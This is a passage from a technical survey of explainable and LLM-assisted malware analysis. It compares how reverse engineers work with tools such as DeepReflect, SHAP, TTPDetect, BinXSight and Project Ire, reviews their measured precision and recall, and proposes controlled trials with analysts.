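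Explanation is a small part of the research on compiled programs. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a survey of 246 papers, assigns 41 to malware detection, 37 to family classification and only four to explainable AI, although it counts each paper only under its main task. Some researchers have read the highlighted code themselves, as Herath and colleagues did with CFGExplainer's top blocks, but they usually had no labels to compare it with.

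### How reverse engineers read a program

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 experienced reverse engineers recreate a recent job, nearly all of them sharing their screens. Five worked on malware at least part of the time and the other eleven looked for security flaws, but both groups followed much the same process.

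They usually began with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 listed the program's text strings and the system functions it calls, and seven ran the program to see what it did. They then skimmed selected functions for familiar signs, such as names, constants and patterns of control flow. One malware analyst saw the addresses of several well-known websites in botnet code, followed by calls that connect to them, and concluded that the code was checking for an internet connection.

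Skimming the code raised specific questions, which participants answered with small experiments. Thirteen ran the code under chosen conditions, mostly in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory. The answers led participants to go back and skim other functions. Nine sometimes read code line by line, but Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

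An explanation would have to supply something different at each stage:

| Stage | What the analyst does | What an explanation would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Lists strings and system functions | Names such as `open` and `send` instead of node numbers |
| Scanning | Chooses functions and skims them | A short ranking of functions, linked to the disassembly, with their callers and callees |
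| Experiments | Runs the program under chosen conditions | A claim that a test could refute, such as "B4 sends the bytes that B3 scrambled" |

An explanatory subgraph is most useful for scanning. It could show an analyst where to pause the toy program, but not what the debugger will find there. Its size is also a problem, because a fifth of a large CFG can be more than a thousand blocks. Someya and colleagues' FCGAT uses functions as its unit, which fits these observations better because the participants mostly chose whole functions to examine.

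One malware analyst avoided any function with 100 references to it, assuming the compiler had added it. This rule might have filtered out some of the compiler routines that explainers singled out in earlier experiments. All 16 participants preferred tools that connect their results to specific lines of code, so analysts would probably make little use of a graph shown separately from the code.

The study describes what experienced people do but does not show which methods work best. The participants chose their own examples, and three showed a practice program because their real work was confidential.

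### Three programs with marked functions

Downing, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) tested their tool, DeepReflect, against malware whose source code was available. DeepReflect looks for code in a malicious program that is unlike the code in harmless programs. It doesn't explain a detector's verdict.

DeepReflect describes each basic block with 18 numbers. Two measure the block's position in the CFG, six count types of instruction, and ten count calls to system functions by category, such as network or file calls. An autoencoder, trained only on harmless programs, learns to compress and rebuild these numbers. A badly rebuilt block is unusual, so DeepReflect flags the function that contains it. In the toy program, the XOR loop would stand out only if such loops were rare in the harmless training programs. If the autoencoder had trained on enough backup tools, it would rebuild the loop well and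 DeepReflect would not flag its function.

To label functions as malicious or harmless, Downing and colleagues took the source code of the botnet program rbot and two pieces of banking malware, Pegasus and Carbanak. They marked the functions that carry out malicious behaviour, such as recording keystrokes, then used strings and system calls to find the same functions in the compiled programs. They couldn't find 14% to 30% of the malicious functions, depending on the program, so those functions are wrongly labelled harmless.

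The table shows the results at the strict setting the team used for most of its later experiments. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are malicious. The last column gives the precision of flagging functions at random, calculated from the published counts.

| Program | Functions | Malicious | Flagged | Flagged and malicious | Precision | Random precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
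| rbot | 440 | 92 | 62 | 39 | 63% | 21% |
| Pegasus | 536 | 49 | 102 | 22 | 22% | 9% |
| Carbanak | 2,236 | 56 | 77 | 8 | 10% | 2.5% |

DeepReflect did two to four times better than chance on all three programs. This is more direct evidence than a fidelity score, because the labels don't come from the model under test. But an analyst working on Carbanak would read about ten flagged functions for each malicious one, and would miss 48 of the 56 malicious functions.

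The paper's two best-known figures make the tool look better than this. They are that DeepReflect finds 80% of malicious components, compared with 43% for CAPA, a tool that uses handwritten rules, and that it reduces the number of functions to review by 85%. These figures come from different settings. For the first, the team chose a separate threshold for each program so that the tool would find 80% of the malicious functions, so the 80% was chosen in advance. The false alarm rate at that level was about 25%, which for a program like Carbanak would mean false alarms on roughly 545 harmless functions. The 85% reduction comes from the strict setting, which found only about 40% of the malicious functions.

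### When a classifier's explanation misses the malicious code

Downing and colleagues also used the labels to test SHAP, the method based on Shapley values. They trained a neural network to identify a program's malware family or classify it as harmless, and it was 83.91% accurate on test programs. SHAP then scored each block by its contribution to the network's classification.

| Program | DeepReflect, precision among the top 100 | SHAP, precision among the top 100 |
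|---|---|---|
| rbot | 62.9% | 48.7% |
| Pegasus | 22.9% | 13.8% |
| Carbanak | 11.1% | 1.0% |

On Carbanak, SHAP did worse than the 2.5% expected from random choice. It may still have described the network correctly, because code that identifies a malware family need not be harmful.

The comparison doesn't show that explaining a classifier is always the worse method. The network was a modified image classifier, not a GNN, and it used simpler block features because it failed to learn from DeepReflect's. An autoencoder with those simpler features also did worse than DeepReflect, so the features account for part of the difference. The comparison also covered only three programs.

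One of DeepReflect's errors suggests an advantage for call graphs. It missed the rbot function `DDOSAttack()`, which launches an attack that floods another computer with traffic but calls three other functions to carry out most of it. Downing and colleagues suggest treating a function as suspicious if it calls suspicious ones. A GNN on an FCG could learn to do this through message passing.

The labels also depend on judgement. Two functions in Pegasus that looked like false alarms turned out to be malicious, including one that erases the history of remote connections, and the team corrected their labels. Such corrections favour the tool if nobody checked the unflagged functions as carefully.

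Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Method of Malicious Function Based on Binary Reconstruction*, kept the autoencoder but described whole functions, using a CFG that spans the entire program. In their test, their tool MalMiner found 80.1% of malicious functions, the same share as DeepReflect, with a false alarm rate 15.8 percentage points lower.

### What five analysts found in the flagged code

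For malware without source code, Downing and colleagues recruited five analysts with two to seven years of experience. The analysts examined 177 randomly chosen functions that DeepReflect had flagged in the 25 largest malware families. Each function took 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. Among the 119 functions with consistent labels, 60.5% were malicious, with a margin of error of about nine points. This is close to the result for rbot and much better than the results for the two banking programs. Since the analysts looked only at flagged functions, we can't tell from their labels how much malicious code the tool missed.

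DeepReflect flagged an average of 24 functions per program out of 664. At 15 to 30 minutes per function, reviewing the flagged ones would take 6 to 12 hours, while reviewing all 664 would take at least 166 hours. However, the flagged functions were larger, averaging 96 blocks compared with about 17 for all functions, so they contained roughly a fifth of the code. That estimate is uncertain because the paper reports a higher maximum block count for flagged functions than for all functions, which is impossible.

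Reading every function isn't a realistic alternative. The people Votipka and colleagues observed chose a few functions after looking at strings and system calls. A fairer test would compare DeepReflect's 24 functions with the first 24 an analyst would choose without it.

One analyst tried DeepReflect on Mikey, a malware sample he had analysed before. The tool flagged 15 functions, 13 of them malicious, and ranked the two false alarms in the bottom third. It also led him to an interesting component he had missed the first time. This is encouraging, but he already knew the program, so the trial couldn't measure how much time the tool saves.

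### Names and locations in Android apps

Android apps make some of this easier because the names of system functions remain readable. Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs*, built a detector whose features are system functions taken from an app's call graph. They limited the number and types of features to make the effect of each one easier to see. They report that the detector is about as accurate as existing models and that its explanations relate an app's behaviour to its malware family.

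A list of such functions is close to what an analyst looks for in the overview. If the function that sends text messages contributes most to a verdict, the analyst can look up its callers in the app. But checking an explanation against a family's known behaviour is a weaker test than checking it against labelled code. An advertising library in the app might call the same system function for a harmless reason, and a list of names wouldn't show which call mattered.

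The 2025 Android detector that uses graph attention to locate malicious code reportedly found 97.92% of malicious classes and 97.23% of malicious methods, with F1 scores of 95.75% and 92.92%. These figures imply that about 94% of the classes and 89% of the methods it marked were malicious, which is far better than DeepReflect's results on Windows programs. Android's readable names and clearly separated methods probably help. Copied apps might also have raised the scores, if the same payload appeared in the training data.

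### A language model that follows the call graph

Large language models can describe code in words. They usually work on decompiled code, which is approximate source code that a tool reconstructs from machine instructions. A real program can be too long for a model to process at once, so many systems use a graph to choose which parts to give it. MalLoc (2025) uses the model to locate the harmful payload in an Android app, while other systems use it to identify attack techniques, write a summary or give a verdict.

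*Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TTPDetect, which matches functions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It starts with functions that call no others and works up the call graph, using summaries of the called functions to name and summarise each caller. It then selects likely pairs of function and technique. For each pair, the language model can request the code of other functions, including the callers, until it has enough context to decide whether they match. Written guidelines for each technique state what the code must contain and how to distinguish the technique from similar ones.

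The guidelines address a common kind of error. In one example, a function removes hooks, which are pieces of code that security software inserts into system libraries to monitor a program. The correct technique is "Impair Defenses". With a simpler prompt, the model also chose "Indicator Removal", which means deleting evidence such as log files, apparently because both involve removing something. Its explanation began with the function's name, `unhookModuleExports`, which was not in the original program. A language model had supplied the name in the first step, so an early naming mistake could become evidence for a later conclusion.

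Xuan and colleagues compiled the source code of 18 leaked malware projects, removed the names and matched the resulting functions to the source. Two of the authors labelled the functions independently, then settled their disagreements. In the main test, systems had to decide whether each of 181 functions used each of 14 techniques. The correct answer was yes for 140 of the 2,534 pairs of function and technique. In the table, recall is the share of those 140 that a system found, averaged over the techniques.

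| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, decompiled code only | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Simple prompt, with generated names and summaries | 82.9% | 75.0% |
| TTPDetect without callers and callees | 85.4% | 74.3% |
| TTPDetect without guidelines | 77.8% | 86.6% |
| Full TTPDetect | 93.3% | 93.8% |

Without the call graph search, TTPDetect missed about a quarter of the techniques, which suggests that an isolated function often doesn't contain enough evidence. For example, one function in the labelled malware collects browser cookies in a file, and only other code can show whether the malware later sends that file to an attacker.

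The test was easier than a real search because 93 of the 181 functions contained at least one of the techniques. In the compiled version of Alina, one of the labelled programs, the team found only 28 function-technique pairs among 4,474 functions. The model may also have seen some of the leaked source code in training. However, the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

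Xuan and colleagues also ran TTPDetect on eight malware programs without source code. People confirmed 83 of its 95 findings, or 87%. Expert reports existed for only two of the programs, and TTPDetect found six of the seven techniques they described. It also found 21 techniques that the reports left out. The scores in all these tests cover only the choice of technique, not the written reason for it, so a correct answer could rest on a faulty argument.

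### Summaries and verdicts in words

*BinXSight* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs to summarise whole programs. It starts with an FCG and adds connections between functions with similar code, between functions next to each other in the file, and between functions and the data they use. An algorithm then divides the graph into modules, each small enough for a language model to read at once. The model summarises the modules that seem most important and combines those summaries into one description.

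The extra connections make up for some gaps in the call graph. In the Mirai botnet, one function starts the network attacks through function pointers. Grouping functions only by their calls puts the attacks and the function that starts them into separate modules, so the model can't use the relationship between them. The extra connections between similar attack functions help keep them in one module.

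Liu and colleagues tested the summaries on 110 programs, 19 of them malicious. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference descriptions from documentation and source code comments, or from threat reports when there was no source code. Three experts then spent 336 hours correcting them. BinXSight's summaries had an average similarity of 0.61 to these references, compared with 0.50 for the best alternative and 0.56 for a version with only the FCG. The similarity score comes from a model that turns each text into numbers and compares them.

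GPT-5.4 also wrote BinXSight's summaries, so a shared style could have raised the score. That doesn't seem to be the main reason for the result, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same. A bigger concern is that similar texts can contradict each other on an important point. In one of the team's examples, a tool that decrypts files after a ransomware attack looked like encryption software when the model summarised its functions separately. A summary with "encrypts" instead of "decrypts" could still score well on similarity while making the recovery tool look like ransomware.

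BinXSight takes an average of 24.3 seconds per program, not counting decompilation, partly because it skips modules that seem less important. It gives priority to modules with long functions and code that doesn't come from known libraries. A malware author could therefore try to hide a few short malicious functions in a large, otherwise harmless program.

In a separate study, 15 professional reverse engineers and 12 doctoral students in security rated the summaries from 0 to 10. Each examined ten programs independently before rating BinXSight's summary and the best alternative, without knowing which was which. BinXSight's average ratings on five questions, including helpfulness and completeness, ranged from 7.05 to 8.00, while the alternative's ranged from 3.95 to 4.49. Because the participants had already examined the programs, they were well placed to notice errors. But the ratings are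 opinions, and the study didn't measure whether the summaries helped anyone understand a program faster or more accurately.

Microsoft's Project Ire, announced in August 2025, goes further and decides whether a file is malicious. It reconstructs the CFG with angr and another analysis tool, and a language model then investigates individual functions and records its findings. A separate tool checks the final report against this record and against statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. On a public collection of Windows drivers, Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. On nearly 4,000 difficult files that Microsoft had set aside for experts, precision was 0.89 and recall was 0.26, so it missed about three quarters of the malware. As with TTPDetect, these scores measure the final answers and not the reasons.

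### A subgraph or a written account?

Suppose a GNN flags the toy program because of a start-up routine that is common in the malware it was trained on. A faithful explainer would highlight the routine, so an analyst could see that the verdict was not based on harmful behaviour. A language model would more likely describe how the program opens a file, scrambles it and sends it away. That description might be correct, but it would hide the fault in the detector.

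The better choice therefore depends on the job. Someone who needs to know what a file does can use the written account, whether or not it matches the GNN's calculation. But deciding whether to trust the GNN requires knowing which code it used, and a fluent description of the program doesn't show that. A subgraph is meant to show it, though someone still has to interpret the subgraph.

Analysts also need to check a written account, because a false statement can look as convincing as a true one. This is easier if each statement names the function it describes, because they could then open that function and test the claim, much as Votipka's participants tested their own ideas.

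Researchers could combine the two methods by giving a language model only the explanatory subgraph and asking what that code does. This would focus the description on the code that affected the detector, though it still wouldn't reveal why the detector responded to it. They could also test a description of the whole program as Fidelity+ does, by removing the functions the description mentions and running the GNN again. If the verdict stays the same, those functions weren't necessary for it, though the description may still be true of the program.

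### Measuring whether explanations help

Downing's analysts labelled functions, Liu's participants rated summaries, and reviewers confirmed or rejected TTPDetect's findings. These experiments with DeepReflect, BinXSight and TTPDetect are useful tests of the tools' output, but none was a controlled trial comparing analysts with and without the tool, so they don't show whether the tools help analysts work faster or make fewer mistakes.

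Researchers have also measured reverse engineers at work. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 39 novices and 33 experts for a total of 16,325 minutes, almost four hours per person, as they analysed two unfamiliar programs. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which DREAM++, a decompiler designed to produce more readable code, significantly improved the ability of both students and professionals to analyse malware, so a trial can detect the effect of a better tool.

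A similar trial for GNN explanations could give every analyst the same unfamiliar malware. One group would receive the 20 functions that an explainer ranks highest, another would receive 20 large functions chosen at random, and a third would work with its usual tools. The researchers would record how long each analyst took and how many of the program's known behaviours they identified. The trial should also include some deliberately wrong explanations, to test whether analysts notice the errors or simply reach the wrong answer sooner.
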